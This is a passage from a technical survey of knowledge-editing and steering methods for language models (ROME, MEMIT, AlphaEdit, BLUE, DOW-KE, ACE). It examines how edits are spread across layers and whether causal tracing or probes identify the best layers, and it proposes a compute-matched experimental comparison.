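For example, suppose the key k = (1, 2) has the value (1, 0) and the target is (0, 1). The edit changes the value for k by the full (−1, 1). If C is the identity matrix, the value for the perpendicular key (2, −1) doesn't change, while the value for (0, 1) changes by 40% as much as the value for k, because the two keys overlap. If ordinary text uses the second entry four times as heavily as the first, C⁻¹ reduces that 40% to 25%. ROME therefore directs side effects towards keys the model rarely uses.

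After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on zsRE, a question-answering test set. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### Dividing the change among five layers

ROME was designed to edit one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) inserted thousands of facts together by spreading each change over all the layers that causal tracing had identified. Later studies edit layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B.

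MEMIT computes one target vector z per fact, for the residual stream at the last edited layer L. It then updates the layers from the bottom up. If h is the current activation at layer L, MEMIT asks layer l to supply

r = (z − h) / (L − l + 1)

and recalculates h after each update. Suppose the required change is 10 units. Layer 4 should supply 10/5 = 2, which leaves 8. Layer 5 should supply 8/4 = 2, and so on until layer 8 supplies the last 2. *MetaKE* still used this division in 2026.

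The update at each layer is

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the keys of all the new facts, the columns of R are the changes requested for them, and C₀ is a multiple of the average kkᵀ over ordinary text. This is the least-squares compromise between giving the new keys their new values and leaving the old keys alone. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't have to reach its target exactly.

After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, MEMIT's efficacy was 96.7% and ROME's was 21.0%. ROME also destroyed nearly all unrelated knowledge, reducing specificity from 27.0% to 0.9%, while MEMIT reduced it to 26.6%. But ROME made its edits one after another and MEMIT made them all together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra layers helped. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) compares the methods when both edit GPT-J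 one fact at a time. GPT-J lost almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT, although new edits succeeded less often with MEMIT.

### When a layer achieves less than its share

MEMIT's compromise with old knowledge means that a layer usually supplies less than requested. For a single new fact with key k, the update achieves a fraction

a / (1 + a), where a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

of the requested change. If a is 1, the layer achieves half. A key that resembles those of ordinary text has a small a, so the layer achieves even less.

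*DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this shortfall on Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit is a successor to MEMIT that restricts updates to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Each layer made about half its share of the change. For the same change of 10 units, the division would be as follows.

| Layer | Requested | Achieved | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
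| 5 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 7.88 |
| 6 | 2.63 | 1.31 | 6.56 |
| 7 | 3.28 | 1.64 | 4.92 |
| 8 | 4.92 | 2.46 | 2.46 |

Each layer's shortfall carries over to the layers above it. The last layer has to supply almost half of the total change instead of a fifth, and 25% of the change is still missing at the end.

The measured shortfall was larger, at about 33%, because a change also weakens and drifts from its intended direction as it passes through the layers. The cosine between the intended direction and the one that arrived at layer 8 fell by a factor of roughly 0.73 per layer. If we treat that factor as the share of a change that survives each layer, the calculated shortfall is 34%, close to the measured value.

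Editing more layers helps because each layer adds part of the change that is still missing. In a simple calculation that assumes no losses along the way, editing one layer leaves 50% of the change missing, two leave 38%, three leave 31% and five leave 25%. Chen and colleagues also found that the gap shrank as they went from one layer to five, but it never closed. Scaling up every update made the edits more effective but damaged unrelated facts.

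### Alternatives to an even split

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* that the even split gives the lower layers the wrong targets. To rule out errors from imperfect weight updates, they added each layer's share directly to its feed-forward output. The last edited layer's share raised the probability of the new answer by nearly 1, but the first edited layer's share raised it by less than 0.1. When they computed a separate target for each layer, each layer raised the probability by nearly 1 on its own.

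The first result is a weaker objection than it seems, because a fifth of a change isn't supposed to produce the answer alone. Stronger evidence is that the divided targets differed more in direction from the separately computed ones at lower layers. As we would expect if directions change with depth, a change that works at layer 8 isn't simply a larger version of one that works at layer 4.

Editing two layers, each with its own target, seems to be enough. When Li and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B from the bottom up and computed a new target for each layer, layer 4 took 25 optimisation steps, layer 5 took 11 and layer 6 took fewer than one on average. Their method, BLUE, therefore edits only the first and last of the critical layers. In a test of 2,000 CounterFact edits made in batches of 100, BLUE raised MEMIT's efficacy on Llama-3-8B from 65.65% to 99.57% and its specificity from 51.6% to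 83.8%.

The gain averaged 35.59% over four editing methods, three models and two test sets, but it depended heavily on how poorly the original method had performed. On GPT-J, for example, MEMIT's efficacy on CounterFact rose only from 98.55% to 99.70%.

Other proposals keep all the layers but change their targets. *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the changes in neighbouring layers perpendicular so that they don't repeat each other. FE (2026) computes a target at the lowest edited layer, then runs the model forward to get matching targets for the layers above. When Chen and colleagues tested targets of this kind, each layer still achieved only about half of its target.

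The paper's own method, DOW-KE, adjusts the updates to all the layers together by gradient descent on the edited model's final answer, without intermediate targets. If layer 4's contribution fades as it passes through later layers, the gradient reflects this, and other layers can make up for it. The table shows an overall score out of 100 (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity) after 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

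| Model and test set | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit with BLUE | FE | DOW-KE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 59.9 | 84.6 | 89.3 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 82.6 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 80.7 | 90.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 77.4 | 83.9 | 89.5 | 78.0 | 87.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 26.1 | 57.4 | 57.0 | 56.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 55.0 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 61.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 46.5 | 49.3 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 54.4 |

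DOW-KE had the best score in five of six cases. It also protects existing knowledge in ways that AlphaEdit doesn't, so joint optimisation may not explain the whole improvement. A narrower test on Llama-3-8B compared two versions adjusted to the same specificity, about 78%. Direct optimisation of the weights raised generalisation from 90.1% to 95.6%, which is better evidence that the layers should be edited together.

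MEMIT's low scores in these tests aren't only due to splitting each edit evenly across layers. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama-3-8B after about 2,000 successive edits, while a single batch of 10,000 edits still worked. They attribute the failure to weight changes that build up from one edit to the next. Their remedy keeps a running total of the keys of earlier edits and, apart from rounding errors, gives the same weights as a single batch.

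Updates at several layers can also cause harm together that none of them causes alone. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examines a model after a series of MEMIT edits to five layers. The model's confidence had become a worse guide to whether its answers were right, and a related measure of spread, which is 1 for the unedited model, had fallen to 0.62. Applying any one layer's update alone left this measure between 0.97 and 1.03, so a layer-by-layer sweep would have found no problem. Removing any one of the five updates restored it only to 0.79–0.85.

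### One layer for every fact

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, ask whether editing one well-chosen layer is enough. They edited GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, on five test sets. For each fact, they tried every layer and recorded the best. They compared these results with those from the single layer that did best on average, which they call the golden layer.

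In most cases, the fixed layer worked almost as well as the best layer for each fact. On zsRE with Llama-2-7B, its efficacy was 96.7%, compared with 96.9% for the best layers. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a set of biographies, where the fixed layer reached 82.6% against 89.0% for GPT-2 XL and 85.4% against 93.0% for Gemma. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the 15 combinations of model and test set, but its size matters more than its significance because a fixed layer can never do better than the best layer for each fact.

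Finding the golden layer by trial requires editing at every layer. Datta and colleagues estimate it from gradients instead. For each query in a small sample, they calculate how the model's loss on the old answer depends on each layer's weights, and do the same for the new answer. A layer's score is the dot product of the two gradients, summed over the queries:

score(l) = Σ g_old(l) · g_new(l)

Suppose a layer has only two weights. If the gradients for the two answers are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the query adds 4 to the layer's score, because the same adjustment affects both answers similarly. If they are (2, 1) and (−1, 2), it adds 0. Scoring all the layers takes two backward passes per query and no trial edits. On GPT-2 XL, this method was about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, while causal tracing was sometimes no faster.

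The layers chosen this way also gave better edits than those chosen by causal tracing, though usually not by much. On GPT-2 XL, the overall score improved by 1.94% on average. The largest improvement in efficacy was 19.2%, for Gemma on WikiBio. For GPT-2 XL on WikiBio, efficacy was 68.9% with causal tracing, 74.8% with the gradient method and 82.6% at the golden layer.

This seems to conflict with the results on steering, where choosing the best layer for each question raised average steerability by more than half. One difference is that ROME computes a new target value for every fact, and gradient descent can adapt that value to whichever layer we choose. Steering usually adds the same vector for every input, so the layer is one of the few things we can adjust for each one. The BLUE experiments support this explanation, since every critical layer could produce the new answer once it had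 its own target.

But an adaptable vector can't be the whole explanation, because choosing the layer for each input still helped when Gadgil and colleagues predicted a separate steering vector for each input. The measures also differ. Efficacy can't exceed 100%, so a golden layer at 97% leaves almost no room for improvement, whereas steerability has no upper limit. Interventions at two layers might both produce the right answer, even if the model favours it much more strongly with one than the other.

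ROME changes how a model recalls a fact at one known token, the last token of the subject's name. But a steering vector for a trait such as wanting allies has to work on statements with different wordings and intended answers, for which the model may use different layers. The golden-layer result therefore applies to inserting facts with a fitted target, and only to editing one layer at a time. It doesn't show that editing one layer works as well as editing several for thousands of facts, or for questions that use a fact indirectly.

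### Editing early and late layers together

MEMIT spreads its edit over neighbouring layers in the lower part of the model. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an edit should also reach much higher layers. Causal tracing is meant to locate the layers that recall the old answer, but the useful layers for editing are those where the model treats the old and new answers differently.

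To find them, they ran 10,000 prompts through LLaMA-7B and used the logit lens to track both answers' ranks across layers. In the low layers, the old answer rose in rank at the subject's last token, while the new one barely moved. In the middle layers, both rose at the prompt's last token, so attention seemed to carry over any answer of the right kind. In the early high layers, the old answer kept rising while the new one fell.

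Their method, JEEP, edits the feed-forward blocks at both of the places where the answers separate. It optimises the two target vectors together so that the changes don't conflict, and it limits the size of both vectors. In the low layers, it divides the remaining change by √(L − l + 1) instead of L − l + 1. With five layers, the first is assigned 45% of the change instead of 20%, which helps to offset the shortfall described above.

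After 10,000 false facts, editing only the high layers gave an overall score of 66.3, editing only the low layers gave 84.1, and editing both gave 85.9. Most of the effect comes from the low layers. When the edit was split evenly across the low layers, the combined score was 85.4, so the high layers seem to add a little over one point. Adding the high layers helped only when the two edits were coordinated. Computing and applying them separately gave 83.3, which is worse than editing the low layers alone.

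There is more reason to edit at several depths when a question uses the new fact in a later step. Suppose MEMIT makes Houston the capital of Texas. The edit takes effect when the edited layers receive the key for "Texas". With the Dallas prompt, the model works out the state internally, so those layers may never receive that key, in which case the model would still answer "Austin".

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studies two-step questions about edited facts, such as which country Mark Trumbo's sport comes from after an edit changes his sport. It distinguishes query neurons from value neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Query neurons represent the intermediate idea, here the sport, and activate value neurons in later layers, which directly make the final answer more probable. Disabling the top 100 query neurons in one layer of GPT-J reduced performance on two-step questions by 46.2%,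 and disabling those in another layer reduced it by 61.9%.

ACE ranks layers by the importance of their query and value neurons and edits the highest-ranked layers of both kinds. The table shows accuracy on multi-step questions when ACE leaves out some of these layers, with the relative loss in brackets.

| Model | All selected layers | Without top three query layers | Without top two value layers |
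|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 46.5% | 38.8% (−16.51%) | 34.0% (−26.87%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% | 45.3% (−22.29%) | 34.7% (−40.45%) |

Yang and colleagues highlight losses of 16.51% from leaving out query layers and 40.45% from leaving out value layers, but the first figure comes from GPT-J and the second from Qwen3-8B. Within each model the difference is smaller, though leaving out two value layers still caused a larger loss than leaving out three query layers.

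Editing fewer layers could explain part of this loss, but adding layers to other methods made little difference. Going from seven layers to nine on GPT-J raised MEMIT's accuracy from 39.0% to 39.5%, while ACE's rose from 43.6% to 46.5%. The choice of layers therefore seems to matter more than the number.

The comparison with other editors is harder to interpret. ACE's average accuracy was 7.9 percentage points above that of the strongest alternative on GPT-J and 29.5 points above it on Qwen3-8B. Its leads over PMET, a variant of MEMIT, were larger, at 9.44 and 37.46 points. But on GPT-J, MEMIT did much better than ACE when only one fact in the chain had changed (64.3% against 45.3%). ACE also uses multi-step prompts to compute its edits, whereas standard editors use single-step prompts, so some of its advantage may come from the prompts rather than the choice of layers.

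### When the old fact returns

An edited model can give the new answer to a direct question and its rephrasings but return to the old one in a different context. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The model completes "The President of the United States is" correctly, but answers "Joe Biden" when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before that prompt.

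The tests used three kinds of added text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, a repetition of the old answer, and a question like the one above. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer on altered CounterFact prompts.

| Method | Layers edited | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| R-ROME | One | 55.0% | 64.4% | 40.5% |
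| MEMIT | Several | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| PMET | Several | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Several | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Editing several layers gave no consistent protection. MEMIT did better than ROME, especially with repetition, but PMET did worse than ROME on all three kinds of text and AlphaEdit did worse on two. These rates probably overstate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues selected cases that had shown the problem. The added text also contains the old answer, so the model could be copying it from the prompt. Putting a wrong answer in front of questions about facts the model learned in its original training would show how much of the effect is specific to edited facts.

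Their analysis suggests why spreading an edit over neighbouring layers doesn't help. The added text weakened the new fact at the subject's last token in the early layers, but the old answer didn't overtake it there. Attention heads in later layers were the main source of the old answer, which they brought to the last token of the prompt. Disabling the most prominent of these heads reduced the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% after a ROME edit, and from 57% to 37% after a MEMIT edit. The probability of the new answer rose by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so these heads are only part of the cause.

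ROME and MEMIT leave the later attention heads unchanged, but their edits depend on those heads to reach the output. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) measures how much each block contributes to the answer after a MEMIT edit. In a model edited at layers 4 to 8, the feed-forward blocks at those layers contributed about as much as before, while attention's contribution rose sharply at layers 17 to 22. MEMIT's five updates therefore reach the output in much the same way as ROME's single update, through later attention. Xie and colleagues suggest also editing or steering the later attention layers, but they did not test whether this stops the old fact from returning.

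## Testing whether localisation is what made an edit work

An edit that works at a located layer might have worked just as well somewhere else. A lens or probe tests whether we can read a signal such as "Texas" at a certain place, and activation patching tests whether that place influences the answer. To test whether it is the best place to edit, we have to try the edit at other places too.

### Tracing facts and editing them

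Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing points to good layers for ROME. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. For each fact and layer, they compared two numbers:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_original − p_corrupted)

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

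The tracing effect uses the probability of the correct answer, and the rewrite score uses the probability of the answer the edit is meant to produce. Suppose the Space Needle prompt gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92, and corrupting the subject lowers it to 0. If restoring the feed-forward outputs around layer 6 raises it to 0.46, the tracing effect there is 0.46 / 0.92 = 0.5. If an edit at layer 6 raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.90, the rewrite score is 0.88 / 0.98 = 0.90.

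If facts were easiest to change where the model stores them, a larger tracing effect should go with a higher rewrite score. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

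These percentages are partly due to a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the ceiling can't explain everything. Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning, and edits with other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The tracing effect added the most when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite a corrupted subject, which is the task most like causal tracing.

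Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing could then correctly locate where the model recalls a fact and still be a poor guide to where to change it. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

One reply is that tracing finds the wrong components. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up facts about a subject from components that extract the answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching both selected a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. The paper argues that this makes edits less robust and proposes locating the lookup stage instead. The weight counts are evidence that the two methods favour extraction components, but not that the proposed method works better,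 because it selects lookup components by definition.

Tracing results can also depend on wording. In a demonstration of *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring knowledge edits, causal tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the phrasing. That is only one fact, but a method that edits a single layer needs tracing to identify the same layer however the fact is phrased. Choosing a layer for each fact may also bring little benefit, since Datta and colleagues found that one fixed layer usually works almost as well.

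Tracing might still show, on average, which part of a model to edit. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested this on models that start with a row of blank tokens and fill them in over several steps. They applied a four-layer MEMIT edit at different depths in each model and compared its success with the average tracing effect at the same depth. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream.

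Faulty localisation doesn't seem to explain the low figure, because two other methods, one based on gradients and one on switching off feed-forward blocks, each had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream. It seems to arise because edits kept working at depths where the tracing effect had faded. Choosing layers by tracing would therefore miss some good ones but not lead to bad ones. The mismatch was more harmful in a smaller model, DiffuGPT-m, where tracing effects were largest at the subject's first token, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token. Park and Jo chose the layers for their main experiments with a direct sweep on 500 separate facts.

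### When random heads work as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked how much a successful edit reveals about location. They repeated the ITI experiment on Alpaca-7B, trying to make its answers to TruthfulQA more truthful by editing the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads that had the most accurate probes. Editing these heads with difference-of-means vectors worked much better than editing random sets of 16, many of which had no noticeable effect.

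They then trained the edits instead of computing them from averages. If o holds the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and W is the matrix that carries them into the residual stream, the edit adds

(a · o) W b

where training chooses the vectors a and b to favour truthful answers over false ones. The entries of b are zero except at the selected heads. With trained edits, the 16 located heads did about as well as training all the heads together, but so did the random heads. Wang and Veitch also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the full result alone, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

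The located heads probably did better in the first test because of how the vectors were made. If a probe can't separate truthful from false answers at a head, the difference between their average activations is likely to be mostly noise. High probe accuracy therefore helps find heads where a difference of means gives a usable steering vector, but it doesn't show that the model stores truthfulness in those heads. This explanation fits the earlier finding that choosing better heads helped ITI more than it helped trained vectors.

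The trained edits are also only partly local. They write only through the selected heads, but *a* can depend on every head in the layer, so even when an edit is made at a random head, its strength can depend on information from neighbouring heads. A stricter test would restrict *a* to the selected heads too. The located heads still scored slightly higher on multiple-choice tests, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers rather than what the model writes.

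If editing at a random location works as well as editing at the one found by localisation, the edit's success is not evidence that the localised one is special. Any test of localisation therefore needs random locations as a control, with an edit fitted equally carefully at every location.

### A readable layer can be a poor one to edit

Choosing a steering layer by probe accuracy is convenient but can fail badly. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text, audio and images. Their probe worked best at the last layer, 27. Adding a vector for joy there raised the rated probability of joy in the model's text by 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Steering layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55, a gap the researchers describe as 26-fold.

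That comparison is between four edits and one, and each of the four was as large, relative to the activation, as the single edit. Steering layer 18 alone raised joy by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27. With only 30 prompts, the confidence interval for even that result just includes zero. An edit at the last layer is also easy to beat, because no later layers can act on it.

Probe accuracy is sometimes a good guide to which layer to steer. In the speech model HuBERT, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.64 between a layer's probe accuracy for speakers' age and the benefit of steering there, and the best layers for probing and steering were adjacent (13 and 12). In Whisper, another speech model, the correlation for speakers' sex or gender was zero, and the probe did best at layer 9 while steering did best at layer 23.

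An edit can also work where we can't read the answer. A function vector is a steering vector that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested these vectors on 12 tasks and six models. Steering counted as successful if more than 10% of answers were right. Answers counted as readable if, at some layer, the logit lens ranked the right one among the top ten words for more than 10% of prompts. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 passed both tests, ten passed only the steering test, three passed only the reading test and one passed neither.

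For naming capitals, the gap between steering and the logit lens was largest in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering gave the right answer 88% of the time but the logit lens showed it for only 5.6% of prompts. In several tasks, steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32, so choosing the steering layer by where the answer was readable would have meant starting much too late in the model.

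Some of this gap depends on how we read the activations. A small neural network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases that the logit lens missed. Nadaf also took the readings before adding the vector, when the model may not have been doing the task. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, adding the vector raised the share of readable answers about an object's colour from 1% to 92%. The lens also reads only the next token, whereas steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the next few tokens.

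Pettyjohn and colleagues compared reading with editing at six kinds of activation within the layers of Llama-3-8B, including the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. They ranked the six by how many toxic words their lenses showed, and again by how much subtracting a toxicity direction there reduced the toxicity of the model's text. The rank correlation was −0.43. The lenses showed the fewest toxic words in feed-forward outputs, but editing those outputs reduced toxicity the most, by 34%. The lenses showed many toxic words in feed-forward inputs, but editing those inputs made the text more toxic.

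With only six items to rank, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 40% of the time, so the result gives no reason to expect that less readable places are generally better to edit. The best place to edit also differed between models. Attention inputs worked best in GPT-2 but had almost no effect in Llama.

Their results for individual heads were mixed too. Switching off the 15 heads that their preferred lens flagged in Llama-3-8B reduced toxicity by 17%, while switching off random heads increased it by about 5%. But switching off the heads flagged by two other trained lenses changed toxicity by less than 1%, even though all three lenses identified the same head as the strongest. In the 70-billion-parameter model, switching off flagged heads reduced toxicity no more than switching off random ones. The toxic signal was more spread out in that model, with the top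 five heads carrying about 10% of it, compared with 35% in Llama-3-8B.

### Where location did make a difference

Zahedi and colleagues found that an edit's success depended strongly on its location. Besides the Dallas prompts, they tested questions that name a country and expect its capital. At layer 20, swapping the country for another at the country's token made the model answer with the new capital for 73% of pairs, while random edits of the same size never did. When they chose the layer using half the pairs and tested it on the other half, the success rates changed by at most 5 percentage points, so luck in choosing the layer can't explain the result. The swap stopped working after layer 21 or 22 because later tokens already carried information about the country.

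A good location wasn't enough to make the edit work. The same swap almost always failed when the task was to give a word's opposite or translate it into French. Copying the word's whole activation from another prompt still worked for 80–88% of pairs, so the swap failed because its directions were wrong, even though the location was suitable. Those directions came from the Jacobian lens, which did not show these words at their own tokens in the early layers. Checking whether the lens shows a word at its own token is therefore a useful test before attempting this kind of edit.

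Pettyjohn and colleagues also used lenses to choose where to supply a missing fact. They took the difference between activations for a prompt that states the fact and one that leaves it implicit, then added τ times that difference at one layer. They chose the layer where stating the fact most increased the lens's probability for the right answer. The table shows the improvement at that layer as a share of the improvement at the best layer.

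| Model and strength | Lens-chosen layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, τ = 2 | 100% | 82% |
| Llama-3-8B, τ = 4 | 61% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, τ = 2 | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, τ = 4 | 82% | 66% |

At τ = 1, where the final layer is already the best, the lens had no advantage. Stronger edits also did more damage. At τ = 4 on the smaller model, the edit changed the model's most likely next word in 83% of examples at the lens-chosen layer and 95% at the final one. Even so, the right answer's probability was highest at this strength, rising from 1.3% before the edit to 8.3%.

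The final layer is a weak baseline for strong edits. In the smaller model, the lens selected layer 18 or 19 out of 32 in three training runs, so a fixed middle layer might have worked about as well. In the larger model, the best layers were 77 and 78 out of 80, so a middle layer would probably have worked poorly. Such a difference could justify localisation, but the comparison would need to include a middle layer to show it.

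### One location, five models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) applied the same localisation method and edit to five models. It studied long calculations in which the model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In 70–100% of these errors, depending on the model and task, the preference for the wrong sign was strongest in the last quarter of the layers.

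The edit subtracts a direction for the sign from the residual stream. On new calculus problems, it reversed 13 of 14 mistaken minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B. In Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, it reversed between 24% and 70%, depending on the task. In Phi-4 it reversed almost none, even though the signal was just as clearly located. In that model, the decision is spread over about 15 layers, and the chosen sign leads the alternative by a much wider margin. How widely a signal is spread may therefore be a better guide to how easily we can edit it than the depth at which it peaks.

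The controls make these results unusually informative. Edits of the same size in random directions had no effect, and neither did edits at control layers. Agarwal and colleagues chose the layers, directions and criteria for success using 1,000 cases, then tested them on 2,253 new ones. Of their 29 checks, 23 passed, and they reported the six that failed.

Phi-4 seems a natural case for editing several layers together, and *Stories in Space* (2026) gives another reason to try it. Adding a happiness direction at a single layer chosen with probes had an effect there that disappeared within a few layers, but adding it over a range of layers affected the output. In both cases, we would need to rule out that only the total size of the edit matters.

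### A fair comparison

Suppose we want to steer a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and we measure the behaviour with multiple-choice questions. We can start from the 110-setting sweep by Hundia and colleagues, which uses 5,500 answers. To keep compute equal, we allow every other approach up to 5,500 answers too. An approach that tries fewer settings can test each one on more questions.

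| Approach | Layers edited | Settings tried | Questions per setting | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layer | 1 | 3 layers × 5 strengths | 366 | 5,490 |
| Fixed middle layer | 1 | 1 layer × 5 strengths | 1,100 | 5,500 |
| Full sweep | 1 | 22 layers × 5 strengths | 50 | 5,500 |
| Located layer | 1 | 3 layers × 5 strengths | 366 | 5,490 |
| Random set | 3 | 3 sets × 5 strengths | 366 | 5,490 |
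| Located set | 3 | 3 sets × 5 strengths | 366 | 5,490 |
| Sweep's best three together | 3 | 110 single-layer settings, then 5 for the set | 47, then 66 | 5,500 |

The located layer is the best of the three layers with the highest localisation scores. For the located sets, we could take the three highest-scoring layers, then add one set with gaps of at least three layers and another with gaps of at least six, because neighbouring layers tend to repeat the same edit. The random set shows whether any benefit comes from the locations or just from editing three layers. In the last row, the sweep can also edit several layers.

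The comparison has to count the runs used for localisation. The discriminability index d′ needs none, but patching 22 layers with 50 pairs of prompts takes 1,100, which leaves 4,400 answers, or 293 for each of the 15 settings. The compute used to set a baseline counts too. When Gadgil and colleagues predicted a vector for each input, their fixed-layer baseline needed a second sweep, which trained a network at each layer where the prompt might be read.

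Comparing the two approaches at equal compute tests which finds the better edit, but the main attraction of localisation is that it lets us stop early. We should therefore repeat the comparison with only 750 answers for each approach, enough to test 15 settings on 50 questions. That still covers every setting at the located layer, while the sweep has to leave out 95 of its 110. Most of the answers can be reused from the larger comparison.

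Equal dose is harder to arrange, because using the same scale everywhere would favour some depths over others. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the language a model writes in, a scale of 1 was enough at early layers, while a scale of 5 worked best around layer 20. Using the same scale would also give three overlapping vectors a larger total effect than one. It is better to adjust each edit until it changes the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated text by a set amount, and to use the same five amounts for every approach. For three layers whose vectors have an average cosine of 0.65, we could start at 1/2.63 = 0.38 of the single-layer scale and adjust from there. This calibration needs no labelled questions, but it takes more runs for the sweep, so we should report the calibration runs separately.

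We then repeat the procedure with five seeds, each with different training examples, validation questions and random layers. The localisation should use reworded prompts each time, to show whether it keeps finding the same layers. We test each final choice once on 1,000 new questions in three wordings, to measure efficacy and generalisation, and on 1,000 unrelated questions, to measure specificity. Validation scores don't count towards the result, because the highest of several scores is likely to be an overestimate. The budget for one behaviour in one model is as follows.

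| Step | Calculation | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the edits | 7 approaches × 5 seeds × 5,500 | 192,500 |
| Testing them | 7 approaches × 5 seeds × 4,000 | 140,000 |
| Total | | 332,500 |

Testing five behaviours in each of three models would take 15 times as many one-letter answers, or about 5 million. If each question has 200 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model performs about 2 × 8 billion × 200 = 3.2 trillion operations per answer. A processor that completes 200 trillion useful operations per second would finish in about 22 hours. Measuring fluency with 100 longer responses for each final edit would add 7 × 5 × 100 × 15 = 52,500 responses for another model to judge.

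The test set needs to be large because the differences may be small. In the multiple-choice tests by Hundia and colleagues, trying the three layers with the highest d′ gave a median accuracy 2 percentage points below the sweep's. If two edits give different results on 10% of questions, the standard error of the difference between them is about √(0.10 / n). That is 4.5 points with 50 questions and 1 point with 1,000, so only the larger test has a reasonable chance of detecting a 2-point gap. Using five seeds shows how much the results depend on the training data and the layers chosen, but it doesn't reduce this error much because the seeds share the same test questions.

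### Which results would count for each side

Before the test, we should decide the largest difference we would ignore. With a margin of 2 percentage points and side effects held equal, we would interpret the main outcomes as follows.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The located layer beats the random and middle layers and comes within 2 points of the sweep | Localisation finds good layers, and saves work if this also holds with 750 answers |
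| The located layer only matches the middle layer | The localisation score adds nothing to a simple default |
| The sweep beats the located layer by more than 2 points | Direct testing finds good layers that the score misses |
| The located set beats both the random set and the best single-layer approach | Combining located layers improves the edit |
| The located and random sets both beat the single layers by the same amount | Spreading an edit over several layers helps, wherever they are |
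| The sweep's best three match the located set | Several layers may help, but localisation isn't needed to find them |

Two approaches might raise average accuracy equally even if one of them makes many more right answers wrong. We should therefore also compare their reliability, using the share of answers each edit changes from right to wrong, its worst result across the three wordings, and the spread between seeds. A located set that only matched the sweep's average could still be the better choice if it did clearly better on these measures.

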